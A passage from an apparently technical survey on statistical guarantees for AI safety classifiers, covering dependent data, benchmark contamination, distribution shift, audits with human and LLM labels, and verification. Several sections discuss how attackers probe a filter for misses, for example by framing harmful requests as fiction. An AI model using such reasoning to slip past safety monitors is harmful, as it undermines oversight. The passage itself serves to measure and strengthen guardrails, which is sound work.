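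Estimating an average, such as the share of traffic that is harmful, doesn't require a correct label for each item. Nakamura (2025), in *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations*, shows how to estimate such averages from several imperfect human labels per item. The method assumes that errors don't depend on the true label or the content of the text, and Nakamura provides a test of this assumption that requires researchers to label only a small number of items themselves. If Gemini's verdicts are right, the original text labels in the Protect audit violate this assumption, because errors were much more common on acceptable texts than on harmful ones.

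## When examples are repeated, already seen or unlike deployment

A certificate can be wrong even if every label is right, because the bounds so far assume that the examples are independent of each other and of the base model, and that future traffic resembles them. But safety data often contain near-copies, guardrail models may have trained on the benchmarks used to certify them, and attackers look for prompts that the classifier gets wrong.

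### Rows that share a prompt

The larger BeaverTails release has 333,963 rows, each recording one crowdworker's judgement of one prompt-and-answer pair. The rows cover only 99,734 distinct pairs and 16,851 distinct prompts, so a pair appears in 3.3 rows on average and a prompt in about 20. Prompts repeat more than pairs because Ji and colleagues had Alpaca-7B write several answers to each prompt. In the smaller release, each pair has one row, but three-quarters of the prompts have three answers and the rest have six or more.

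Lamb and colleagues computed their BeaverTails certificates as if 300,567 of these rows were independent. But a classifier that handles one prompt badly may get all 20 of that prompt's rows wrong, so the rows provide less evidence than the same number of independent rows would.

Repeated prompts also affect held-out tests. Lamb and colleagues used the data set's own split, which leaves 33,396 rows for testing. If that split assigned rows at random, nearly every test row would share its prompt with a training row, and most would share the answer too. The test error would then be a poor guide to performance on new prompts, and ordinary LoRA would benefit most from the overlap, because a large adaptation can memorise more of the training pairs. If the split kept each prompt's rows together, the test set would contain only about 1,700 prompts. Comparing the prompts in the two public files would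 show which method was used.

The same problem can arise when developers make their own splits. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) describes setting aside 10% of the smaller release's training rows for validation. If these rows were chosen at random, a validation row whose prompt has three answers would have a 99% chance of sharing that prompt with a training row.

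Synthetic data can contain larger groups of related examples. The Qwen Team generated safe and unsafe prompts in pairs with similar wording, such as "How to make a cake" and "How to make a bomb", and translated content into 15 more languages. If both prompts in a pair were translated into every language, the group would contain 32 prompts. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a report on a small guardrail for Russian and English, also describes matching harmful examples with harmless ones on the same topic. Such pairs help train a classifier to ignore superficial wording, but each pair is less informative for certification than two unrelated examples.

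### Counting independent examples

*Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel, 2009) extends the PAC-Bayes bound to dependent examples. It represents the data as a dependency graph, with a point for each example and a line between any two that are dependent. A set of examples with no lines between them is independent, so the ordinary bound applies to it. The method covers the whole sample with such sets.

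Suppose the data consist of separate groups, such as all the rows for one prompt, and the largest group has g rows. We can number the rows within each group and put all the rows numbered 1 in one set, all the rows numbered 2 in another, and so on. Each set contains at most one row per group, so its rows are independent. This takes g sets, which is the minimum because the rows in the largest group must all go in different sets.

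Other graphs allow a cover with a smaller total weight, in which an example belongs to several independent sets with weights that add up to 1. Suppose five examples are arranged in a ring and each depends on its two neighbours. No independent set can hold more than two of them, so splitting them up takes three sets. There are five pairs of non-neighbours, and each example belongs to two of those pairs. If every pair has a weight of one half, each example's weights add up to 1 and the total weight is 2.5. The smallest possible total weight is the fractional chromatic number, χ*. For separate groups, it equals the size of the largest group.

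With probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior at once,

kl(r̂ ‖ R′) ≤ (χ*/n) · [KL(Q‖P) + ln((n/χ* + 1)/δ)].

This is almost the ordinary bound with an effective sample size of n/χ*. The table shows the bound at 95% confidence for a classifier that disagrees with 16% of the labels on 300,000 rows. The 91-bit description comes from the earlier examples. A LoRA-GT adaptation would need 608 bits if it had four 4-bit numbers in each of 36 layers.

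| Rows per group | Effective sample size | Certificate, 91 bits | Certificate, 608 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 16.9% | 18.0% |
| 3 | 100,000 | 17.5% | 19.6% |
| 20 | 15,000 | 19.9% | 26.0% |

Groups of three correspond roughly to the repeated annotations in BeaverTails, and groups of 20 to its repeated prompts. Repetition therefore probably adds about three percentage points to the lowest BeaverTails certificate. The increase is much larger on a small benchmark. With 792 examples, a 91-bit description and a sample error of 14%, the certificate is 33% if the examples are independent and 49% if they come in groups of three.

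Held-out bounds need the same correction. If the BeaverTails split keeps all rows with the same prompt on one side, and each prompt has 20 rows, the held-out bound for ordinary LoRA on the largest Qwen3Guard rises from 14.6% to about 17%.

The largest group determines χ*, even if it is unusual. If one prompt had 60 rows and the average were 20, the effective sample size would be 5,000 instead of 15,000. Ralaivola and colleagues point out that dropping a few rows can then improve the bound, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the classifier's errors. A developer could also keep one random row per prompt, which makes the effective sample size equal to the number of prompts. The certificate would then apply to a distribution in which each prompt counts equally, however many answers it has. If all groups are the same size, there is no reason to discard rows, because the error measured on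 all of them is at least as accurate on average.

*Disentangled Safety Adapters* describes merging repeated annotations of Aegis 2.0 prompts by majority vote. This can improve the labels but doesn't add prompts. Merging BeaverTails annotations the same way would leave about six rows per prompt instead of 20, and the effective sample size would still be at most 16,851.

The chromatic bound is conservative because it holds even if the rows in a group are exact copies. If the crowdworkers' 81.7% agreement rate applies to two labels on the same pair, a classifier with a 16% error rate makes errors on those two labels with a correlation of about one third. The 3.3 rows for a pair then contain about as much information as 1.9 independent rows. That is more than the one row assumed in the bound, but a correlation estimated from the data doesn't provide a guarantee.

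Which rows count as dependent also depends on what the certificate is meant to cover. About 70 crowdworkers labelled an average of some 4,800 rows each. If the certificate covers future labels from the same workers, their habits are a fixed part of the labelling process and create no extra dependence. If it covers newly recruited workers, all rows labelled by one person form a group. The effective sample size then can't exceed about 70, and a certificate based on so few independent examples would be close to useless.

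### Conversations and continuous logs

Grouping works for data with natural boundaries, but a traffic log may have none. For example, a new jailbreak may circulate for an hour, making nearby requests similar. Ralaivola and colleagues handle such sequences by dividing n examples into 2μ consecutive blocks of length a, so that n = 2μa. They assign the blocks alternately to two halves of the data, which leaves a gap of a examples between consecutive blocks in each half.

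If dependence fades with distance, the blocks in each half are nearly independent. The mixing coefficient β(a) measures how much the past can still change the probabilities of events at least a steps later. The bound becomes

kl(r̂ ‖ R′) ≤ (1/μ) · [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2(μ + 1) / (δ − 2(μ − 1) · β(a)))].

The effective sample size is μ = n/(2a), which is 15,000 for a log of 300,000 requests and blocks of ten. The formula also requires β(10) to be below about 1.7 in a million at 95% confidence, which would be hard to check from a log. Longer blocks make β(a) smaller but reduce the effective sample size. The sequence must also be stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour stays the same over time. A steady rise in a new kind of attack would violate this. Liu and colleagues use the same kind of blocks in their bounds for deep networks trained on noisy labels, so those bounds suit sequences better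 than they suit a shuffled data set, where copies of a prompt can appear anywhere.

For multi-turn conversations, grouping is usually better than the block method because turns within a conversation depend on each other, but separate conversations are often unrelated. With ten turns per conversation, 300,000 turns give an effective sample size of 30,000, twice that of the block method, and there is no mixing coefficient to estimate.

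The chromatic bound above requires every example to have the same distribution, which is doubtful for turns. Opening messages differ from later ones, particularly if an attacker starts with harmless questions and escalates. A developer can avoid this problem by treating each conversation as one example. The loss for a conversation could be the share of turns that the classifier misjudges, or 1 if the classifier passes any harmful turn and 0 otherwise. The ordinary PAC-Bayes bound then applies, with n equal to the number of conversations.

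### Base models that have already seen the data

In Lamb and colleagues' certificates, the base model is part of the decoder that defines the prior, so it must not have been trained on the certification sample.

Suppose that a base model has memorised the labels of all 1,344 examples in a benchmark but guesses at random on anything new. A 91-bit adaptation that leaves its behaviour unchanged makes no errors on the sample, so the formula gives a certificate of 5.1%, although the true risk is 50%. The proof relies on a sample rarely being misleading about a classifier chosen before the sample was drawn. Here the classifier was trained on the sample, so the sample can be misleading every time. Counting the base model as part of the description would make the certificate valid again, but the description would then be far too long for a useful certificate on any benchmark.

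Lamb and colleagues stress that the base model may have been trained on other data with the same distribution, which is why a short adaptation can produce an accurate classifier. A developer may even pick the base model by its score on the benchmark, as long as none of the candidates was trained on it. Recording a choice among 1,000 models adds only ten bits to the description.

If a guardrail was trained on a benchmark's training rows but not its test rows, a PAC-Bayes certificate computed on the training rows is invalid, but a test on the held-out rows still works, provided that the two sets don't share prompts.

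Some guardrails were certainly trained on these benchmarks. *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025) lists BeaverDam-7B as a model fine-tuned on the BeaverTails training set, and *ThinkGuard* (2025) trained its guardrail mainly on the same set. A certificate computed on BeaverTails training rows with either model as the base would be invalid.

It is less clear whether the models that Lamb and colleagues certified, which come from the Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard families, were trained on the benchmark examples. Lamb and colleagues describe the benchmarks as standard evaluation sets and say they are "not aware" of them being in the base models' training data. The Qwen Team mentions human-annotated samples when describing its data collection but doesn't name their sources. It also tested its models on BeaverTails, Aegis and OpenAI Moderation. According to *ThinkGuard*, earlier work including Llama Guard 2,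 the predecessor of Llama Guard 3, had "utilized" BeaverTails, which could mean training or testing. *GuardReasoner-VL* describes the first Llama Guard's training data as private.

None of this shows that the certified models saw the certification samples, but the samples are assumed to be independent because no exposure is known. To check this, an outside reader would need a list of the training sources and the steps taken to remove benchmark items. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* has an appendix on sources, licensing and deduplication, which is the right kind of disclosure. A developer can also avoid the question by certifying on examples written and labelled after the base model's release.

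### Changes in traffic and policy

A certificate no longer applies once the guarded model, its settings or the mix of prompts changes. Lamb and colleagues note that recertifying an unchanged classifier takes only one pass over a labelled sample from the new distribution.

Without such a sample, a developer can still limit the increase in risk by making an assumption about the change. If no kind of item becomes more than w times as common as before, the risk grows by at most a factor of w. A bound of 16.9% becomes 33.8% when w is 2. If a share f of the new traffic is of a kind that the old traffic lacked and the rest is unchanged, the new risk is at most

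(1 − f) · R + f.

When R is 16.9% and f is 10%, that is 25.2%. A new policy that reverses the correct verdict on 5% of items has the same effect as a label-error rate of 5% and raises the bound on true risk by five percentage points.

The Qwen Team's tests give some idea of what happens when a different model generates the responses. The team gave prompts from the BeaverTails test set to newer reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and had people label the results. The table compares F1 scores on the original BeaverTails responses and the new ones. For Qwen3Guard, it counts controversial items as unsafe.

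| Classifier | Original responses | Reasoning models' output |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | 84.4 | 71.4 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 68.6 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 86.6 | 84.0 |
| NemoGuard, 8B | 78.5 | 77.9 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 67.9 | 72.0 |

WildGuard lost 13 points, while Llama Guard 3 gained four. Different annotators labelled the two sets, so some of these changes may come from the labels or the proportion of harmful responses. Qwen3Guard's loss may be small partly because its training included output from reasoning models.

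Changes between benchmarks can be much larger. Llama Guard 3 has an F1 score of 99.5 on SimpleSafetyTests and 53.8 on ToxicChat. This difference greatly overstates the effect of unfamiliar text, since the benchmarks also have different policies and different shares of harmful prompts. F1 can fall when harm is rarer, even if the classifier recognises it just as well. For example, a classifier that catches 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones has an F1 of 92 if half of all items are harmful, but only 70 if 7% are. Its overall error rate falls from 7.5% to 5.4%.

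### Attackers who search for errors

Attackers can increase the frequency of the items that the classifier gets wrong. If a filter misses 1% of harmful requests, an attacker who sends 100 independently drawn requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and 300 requests raise the chance to 95%. An attacker who learns from each refusal will probably need fewer. Once a prompt works, other people can copy it. A prompt that made up one in ten million requests when the developer computed the certificate could make up one in a hundred a week later. In that case w is 100,000, and the bound allows any risk up to 100%.

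Lamb and colleagues reply that the certified distribution may include adversarial prompts, and their certificates for Egida do cover jailbreak attempts. But a certificate covers attacks only in the proportions found in the sample. If one type of attack makes up 1% of the sample, missing every instance of it adds only one percentage point to the classifier's overall error.

Including known attacks also doesn't cover an attacker who adapts to the classifier. The theorem assumes that the distribution is fixed before sampling and training, but an adaptive attacker chooses prompts in response to the deployed classifier. Retraining on the new attacks and certifying again gives a valid guarantee for those attacks, but the attacker can then search for errors in the new classifier.

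A developer can certify a finished classifier against one particular method of attack by freezing the classifier, running the attack many times independently and counting the successes. If 300 runs produce none, the binomial bound puts the attack's success rate below 1% at 95% confidence. The result doesn't apply to a different attack, or to the same attack with a larger budget.

### Verifying a whole region

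Formal verification tries to prove that a classifier gives the right verdict on every input in some region. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to guardrails. Texts are discrete, which makes it hard to define a region of similar prompts, so they worked with the numbers that a language model computes from the prompt in its last layer. A simple formula then turns these numbers, x₁ to x_d, into a harm score:

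score = σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b),

where σ is the increasing function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and b and the weights w are learned.

The team drew a box around the points for known harmful prompts, aligned with the directions in which those points vary most. Since σ is increasing, the lowest score in the box is at the corner where each side is at its lower-scoring end. If this score is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. Otherwise, the box contains a point that the classifier would not flag.

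The researchers trained three toxicity classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested each with one large box and several smaller ones. In every test they found a point that the classifier would pass, although they report that the classifiers seemed to do well on ordinary metrics. Lowering the threshold until the classifier caught every harmful prompt in an evaluation set didn't remove these points.

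Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they can't turn the points back into prompts and that some may not correspond to any prompt, so the result doesn't show a successful attack. For example, four harmful prompts could lie at the points (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with both weights equal to 1 and b equal to 3.5. The classifier scores all four at 62% or higher, so it flags them at a threshold of 50%. The smallest box around them has a corner at (−3, −1), where the score is 38%, but none of the prompts is near that corner. With hundreds or thousands of dimensions, the worst corner combines an extreme value in every dimension, so failing the test is weak evidence of a real gap.

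For the largest model, the boxes also missed most new harmful prompts. A single box around the Llama classifier's points contained only 23% of them, and several smaller boxes contained at most 28%. Even if the classifier had passed the test, the proof would not have covered most harmful prompts.

Kezins and colleagues therefore also modelled the harmful points as a mixture of bell-shaped distributions and calculated the share of that mixture above the threshold. This share, the coverage, was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT at the threshold that best balanced missed harms against false alarms. A lower threshold raised BERT's coverage to 100%. These figures are averages over a fitted distribution, so they don't rule out individual failures, and they depend on the fit being good. A held-out test is a more direct way to estimate how often a classifier misses harmful prompts of a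 known kind, because it requires no such model.

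## What a small set of carefully checked labels can guarantee

The bounds on true risk have so far taken the label-error rate η as given. A developer can estimate η from an audit sample of carefully checked labels. The same labels can also be used to test the classifier directly, without the original labels, and this usually gives a tighter bound on true risk.

### Correcting a certificate or testing the classifier

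Suppose reviewers check 1,000 random items and find 100 wrong original labels and 100 wrong classifier verdicts. Suppose also that the classifier has a certificate of 16.9% on its observed risk, matching the lowest that Lamb and colleagues computed for BeaverTails.

A Clopper–Pearson interval turns the 100 wrong labels into limits on η. Its upper end is the binomial bound from held-out testing. For k errors on m items, this is the error rate p that solves

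Σ C(m, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(m − j) = δ, summed over j from 0 to k.

The lower end of the interval is the error rate at which the probability of k or more errors is δ. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the interval to the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. It allows a failure probability of δ/2 at each end, so the chance that either limit fails is at most δ.

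The developer corrects the certificate by adding the upper limit on η. Either number could be too low, so the developer has to split the 5% failure probability between them to get a guarantee at 95% confidence. At 97.5% confidence, the upper limit on η is 12.0%. Recalculating the certificate at 97.5% raises it by less than 0.01 percentage points, because BeaverTails has so many examples. The true risk is therefore at most 28.9%, with 95% confidence.

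To test the classifier directly, the developer ignores the certificate and applies the interval to the classifier's 100 errors. This requires only one bound, which can use the whole 5%, so the true risk is at most 11.7%.

The corrected certificate is so much higher because the additive bound allows for a classifier that repeats every wrong label. Suppose the classifier in the example repeated only 20 of the 100 wrong labels. Its other 80 errors were then on correctly labelled items, and it disagreed with 160 of the original labels. The audit sample contains information about how often the classifier repeats wrong labels, but the corrected certificate doesn't use it.

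The audit can also expose a false noise assumption. Uniform noise implies that the classifier errs equally often on wrongly and correctly labelled items. Here it erred on 20% of the wrongly labelled items and 8.9% of the correctly labelled ones, a gap of more than three standard errors. The developer therefore can't rely on the earlier formula, which assumes uniform noise. With the lower limit on η, 8.2%, that formula would give a true risk of at most 10.4%, a tighter bound than the direct test gives.

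Correcting the certificate still makes sense when the original labels are nearly perfect, because a large data set then gives more information about the classifier than a small audit does. With no wrong labels and 160 classifier errors among the 1,000 items, the corrected certificate is 17.3% and the direct test gives 18.0%. The correction also works for someone who knows η and the certificate but cannot run the classifier on the audited items, such as an outside reader of a company's report.

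Another advantage is that η doesn't depend on the classifier, so one audit can correct the certificates of any number of classifiers. A direct test has to allow for each classifier that the developer tries. If the developer chooses 1,000 candidates before the audit and then picks one with 100 errors, that classifier's bound rises only from 11.7% to about 14%. It is harder to allow for a developer who keeps revising the classifier in response to its audit score, and that developer will eventually need a new audit sample.

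### Adding automatic labels to the audit

Carefully checked labels are expensive, but an LLM can label 100,000 more items cheaply. Two kinds of estimator use the checked labels to correct for errors in the LLM's labels.

The Rogan–Gladen correction comes from epidemiology, where it estimates how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Here the "disease" is a mistake by the classifier, and the "test" is whether the classifier disagrees with the automatic label. Let a be the share of the classifier's mistakes on which it disagrees with the label, and b the share of its correct verdicts on which it does so. Then R′ = aR + b(1 − R), and solving for R gives

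R = (R′ − b) / (a − b).

Uniform noise is the special case where a = 1 − η and b = η. Because the audit measures a and b for the particular classifier, the formula holds even if the classifier's mistakes depend on the label errors, as long as a and b are the same in the audit and in the larger sample.

Suppose the 100,000 new automatic labels came from the same source as the original labels in the example. The classifier disagreed with the original label on 80 of its 100 mistakes and 80 of its 900 correct verdicts, so a is 80% and b is 8.9%. If it disagrees with 15% of the new labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of its true risk is (15 − 8.9)/(80 − 8.9), or 8.6%.

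Prediction-powered inference estimates the bias of the automatic labels and subtracts it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few measurements. Applied to a classifier's risk, the formula is

estimate = (disagreement on the new items) − (disagreement in the audit − true errors in the audit).

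In the example, this is 15% − (16% − 10%) = 9%. If f records whether the classifier disagrees with the automatic label and e records whether it is truly wrong, a 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 · √(variance of (f − e) / n + variance of f / N),

for n audited items and N new ones. The method makes no assumption about how the automatic labels go wrong. The labeller must not have learned from either sample, and both samples must come from the same distribution, though Angelopoulos and colleagues also treat some kinds of shift.

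When the automatic labels are poor, the correction can add more noise than it removes. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, analyse a later version that multiplies the correction by a weight λ:

estimate = (true errors in the audit) + λ · (disagreement on the new items − disagreement in the audit).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses the audit alone. The best weight is λ = Cov(e, f) / [(1 + n/N) Var(f)], which is 0.47 in the example.

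| Method | Estimated true risk | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Audit alone | 10.0% | 0.95 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 8.6% | 1.32 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 9.0% | 0.99 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.47 | 9.5% | 0.77 |

Only the weighted version improves on the audit alone. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is the least precise because it uses the audit only to find a and b. It does not use the most direct evidence, that the classifier was wrong on 100 of 1,000 items, but it can use an audit deliberately selected to contain a high share of mistakes.

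Treating automatic labels as correct would give a standard error of only about 0.1 points, but the estimate itself would be wrong. Nakamura gives a real example from research on how members of the US Congress speak about immigrants. A language model labelled the tone of speeches with about 65% accuracy. Treating these labels as correct would exaggerate the difference between the parties and give a standard error of 0.003 for it. After correction with the human labels, the standard error was 0.020.

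### A test that allows for an imperfect judge

A developer may only need to know whether the true risk is below some limit t. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, built a test for this from the same quantities as the Rogan–Gladen correction. If the true risk were exactly t, the classifier would disagree with a share

q = b + (a − b) · t

of the automatic labels. The test certifies the classifier if the share it actually disagrees with is below

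q − 1.645 · √( q(1 − q)/N + t² · a(1 − a)/n₁ + (1 − t)² · b(1 − b)/n₀ ),

where n₁ is the number of the classifier's mistakes in the audit and n₀ is the number of its correct verdicts. The last two terms under the root allow for error in the estimates of a and b. The factor 1.645 is for 95% confidence.

With the figures from the example and a limit of 12%, q is 17.4% and the threshold is 15.8%. The observed disagreement is 15.0%, so the classifier passes. It would also pass on the audit alone, which puts its true risk at 11.7% or less.

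Feng and colleagues work out when the automatic labels help. With large samples, their test is more likely than the audit alone to certify a classifier whose true risk R is below the limit only if

(a − b)² > [ t² · a(1 − a)/R + (1 − t)² · b(1 − b)/(1 − R) ] / (R(1 − R)).

If R is 10%, the left side in the example is 0.51 and the right side is 1.03, so the developer would do better to ignore the automatic labels. With a at 80%, the automatic labels would help only if b were below about 3.5%.

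The test assumes that the two samples are random draws from the same distribution, that the labeller's errors on different items are independent given the truth, and that the human labels are correct. The developer must also choose the labeller using separate data, or adjust the test for that choice. The paper describes its guarantee as holding for finite samples, but the theorem limits the probability of false certification to 5% plus an error term of unspecified size. That term shrinks with the square roots of N, n₁ and n₀. If a classifier makes few mistakes, n₁ is small even in a large audit. If the labeller makes no errors on the audited items, a is 100%, b is zero, and the formula treats the labeller as perfect, even if the audit covered only 25 items.

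Feng and colleagues tested two small language models as toxicity classifiers on two collections of online comments, Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge that supplied automatic labels. On the SafeRLHF data set, they tested how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers, using Llama judges with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They report that all the methods kept the rate of false certification at about 5%.

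When the judge was reliable, the new test failed to certify models that met the limit much less often than the audit alone did, but not when the judge was poor. Prediction-powered methods usually failed less often than the new test, particularly with poor judges. A version of the new test that was given the exact values of a and b failed least often. Feng and colleagues defend their method as a way to diagnose what is wrong with a judge from a and b. But a developer can calculate both from the audit and still use prediction-powered inference for the guarantee.

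One case from the hate-speech data shows the danger of a very small audit. The classifier was actually wrong on 41% of posts, above the 30% limit. In an audit of 25 posts, the judge happened to disagree with 9 of the classifier's 17 correct verdicts, which put b at 53% and q at 67%. On the large sample, the judge disagreed with only 45% of verdicts, which is below q, so the classifier passed. The Rogan–Gladen estimate from the same numbers is −17%, an impossible value that would have shown the developer that something was wrong. The audit alone gave the right answer in this case, although an audit was misleading in another example.

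Prior knowledge about the judge can make the test more powerful. If a developer is sure that a judge detects at least 80% of mistakes, the test can exclude lower values of a. Feng and colleagues found that such limits helped most with audits of fewer than 50 items. If the limits are wrong, the test may certify unsafe models too often. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, using constrained maximum likelihood. It includes an extension for judges whose accuracy varies between kinds of output.

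### Why automatic labels at most halve the audit

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how many checked labels any such method can save. Let ρ be the correlation between e and f, that is, between the classifier's true mistakes and its disagreements with the automatic labels. With unlimited automatic labels, an unbiased estimator can at best be as precise as an audit that is larger by a factor of

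1 / (1 − ρ²).

Prediction-powered inference with the best weight reaches this factor, so no other unbiased formula can do better. In the example, ρ² is 0.34 and the factor is 1.5. The 100,000 automatic labels therefore improve the estimate about as much as 500 more checked labels would.

They also proved that if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates, ρ² is at most one half, so the factor is at most 2. To see why, suppose that a classifier and a labeller each err on 1% of items, and never on the same ones. They disagree on 2% of items, and only half of these disagreements are the classifier's mistakes. If the two share some errors, those errors don't show up as disagreements, which lowers ρ² further.

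A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee any saving in checked labels. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of items, and the automatic labels count an independently chosen 10% as wrong. The automatic labels then give the right average and agree with the true score on 82% of items, but they contain no information about which verdicts are wrong. The developer can't know in advance that the average is right, and the automatic labels don't help to check it.

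Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest factor by which a judge model could reduce the number of checked labels needed on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, it approached 2 for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers increased the factor, which slightly exceeded 2 for a model that was 5% less accurate than the judge. The tested models are now old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates.

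This condition may not hold for a small safety classifier with a strong LLM as judge. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the classifier, the limit rises to 2/ε. If it makes a tenth as many, automatic labels could in principle replace up to 95% of the audit. But a classifier trained on the same LLM's labels may repeat the LLM's errors, and the savings shrink as the two share more errors. The theorem also applies to crowdworkers. If their majority vote is less accurate than the classifier, their labels can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

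### How many checks rare harm requires

The missed-harm rate concerns only harmful items, so the acceptable items in a random audit do nothing to bound it. If a classifier misses none of m harmful items, the Clopper–Pearson bound on its missed-harm rate is

1 − δ^(1/m).

At 95% confidence, this is roughly 3/m. The table gives the number of harmful items a developer needs for each bound, and the size of the random sample that would contain that many on average.

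| Bound on missed-harm rate | Harmful items, none missed | Random items, 10% harmful | Random items, 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 290 | 2,900 |
| 5% | 59 | 590 | 5,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,990 | 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 29,950 | 299,500 |

Reviewers can certify a miss rate below 1% if the classifier catches all of 299 randomly sampled harmful items. When 1% of traffic is harmful, they have to check about 30,000 random items to find that many. If the classifier misses one, the requirement rises to 473 harmful items. A classifier that truly misses 0.5% of harmful items has only a 22% chance of catching all 299, so even a good classifier will often fail this test.

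Experts could instead write 299 harmful prompts, which would avoid checking so many harmless ones. The bound would then cover the kinds of prompts those experts write, in the proportions they write them. If they never thought of putting a request inside a piece of fiction, the result would give no information about such requests.

### Checking more of the suspicious items

Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups, checks a chosen number of items from each, and weights each group's results by its size. A developer can then check a larger share of the items that look suspicious. This finds more harm for the same effort, but it can hide a large error in the group that looks safest.

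Suppose that reviewers check 1,000 items from each of three groups in a million requests.

| Group | Requests | Harmful among 1,000 checked | Estimated harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier | 10,000 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Passed, middling score | 40,000 | 10 | 400 |
| Passed, low score | 950,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated missed-harm rate is 400 out of 9,400, or 4.3%. But finding no harm among 1,000 low-score requests only shows, at 95% confidence, that at most 0.3% of that group is harmful, which could be about 2,840 requests. The missed-harm rate would then be 26%, even if the estimates for the other two groups were exact. To show that the low-score group contains at most 100 harmful requests, reviewers would have to check about 28,500 of them and find none harmful, almost as many as plain random sampling would require.

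If the classifier scores every harmful request set in fiction as safe, they all fall into the low-score group. A developer who audits only flagged or borderline items will never see them and will mistake the 4.3% for a complete answer. Forming the groups with a second model helps only if that model detects harmful requests that the first one misses.

Combining stratification with automatic labels lets the correction differ between groups. Dorner and colleagues note that this might reduce the number of carefully checked labels needed by somewhat more than a factor of 2, because the judge may be more accurate than the model in some groups even if it is less accurate overall. In their experiments with strong models, however, the reduction rarely exceeded a factor of 2 compared with ordinary stratified sampling.

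### When the audit labels are wrong

All these methods treat the audit labels as true. In Nakamura's simulations, when human labels contain errors, the usual bias corrections produce substantially biased estimates, and their confidence intervals contain the true value less often than they should. Collecting several labels per item can fix this if the errors don't depend on the true label or on the text. That condition would fail if the reviewers all found the same kind of request hard to judge.

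The additive bound applies to the audit as well. If a share ν of the audit labels is wrong, the true risk can exceed the bound from the direct test by up to ν. A developer can estimate ν by having the policy's owner rule on a random part of the audit. Suppose the owner reviews 200 of the 1,000 labels and finds no mistakes. At 97.5% confidence each, ν is at most 1.8% and the direct test's bound is 12.0%, so the true risk is at most 13.9% at 95% confidence overall. This still assumes that the owner's rulings are correct.

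When harm is rare, a few wrong audit labels can make a bound on missed harm much too low or much too high. Suppose reviewers check 30,000 items, of which 300 are harmful. They label 15 of these acceptable, and the classifier makes the same 15 mistakes. It then appears to catch all 285 items labelled harmful, and the bound on its missed-harm rate is about 1%, although it missed 5% of the harmful items in the sample. If reviewers instead mark one in a thousand of the 29,700 acceptable items as harmful, a perfect classifier will appear to miss about 30 of 330 harmful items, or 9%.

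Reviewers can correct the second kind of error with little effort by rechecking every item that they marked harmful but the classifier passed. Rechecking only these items would bias the audit in the classifier's favour, since nobody would recheck the items that both called acceptable. A random sample of those items also needs rechecking, preferably by someone who can't see the earlier verdicts.

If the same LLM labelled the data and audited it, it would probably find almost no wrong labels, and the limit on η would be close to zero whatever the true error rate. Nazeri and colleagues use a trained classifier, which they call a "safety oracle", in place of the true labels, so their bounds concern the outputs that the classifier marks as harmful. Feng and colleagues warn that any bias in the human labels carries over into the certification. They leave open how to certify models on subjective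 tasks, where people disagree about the right label.
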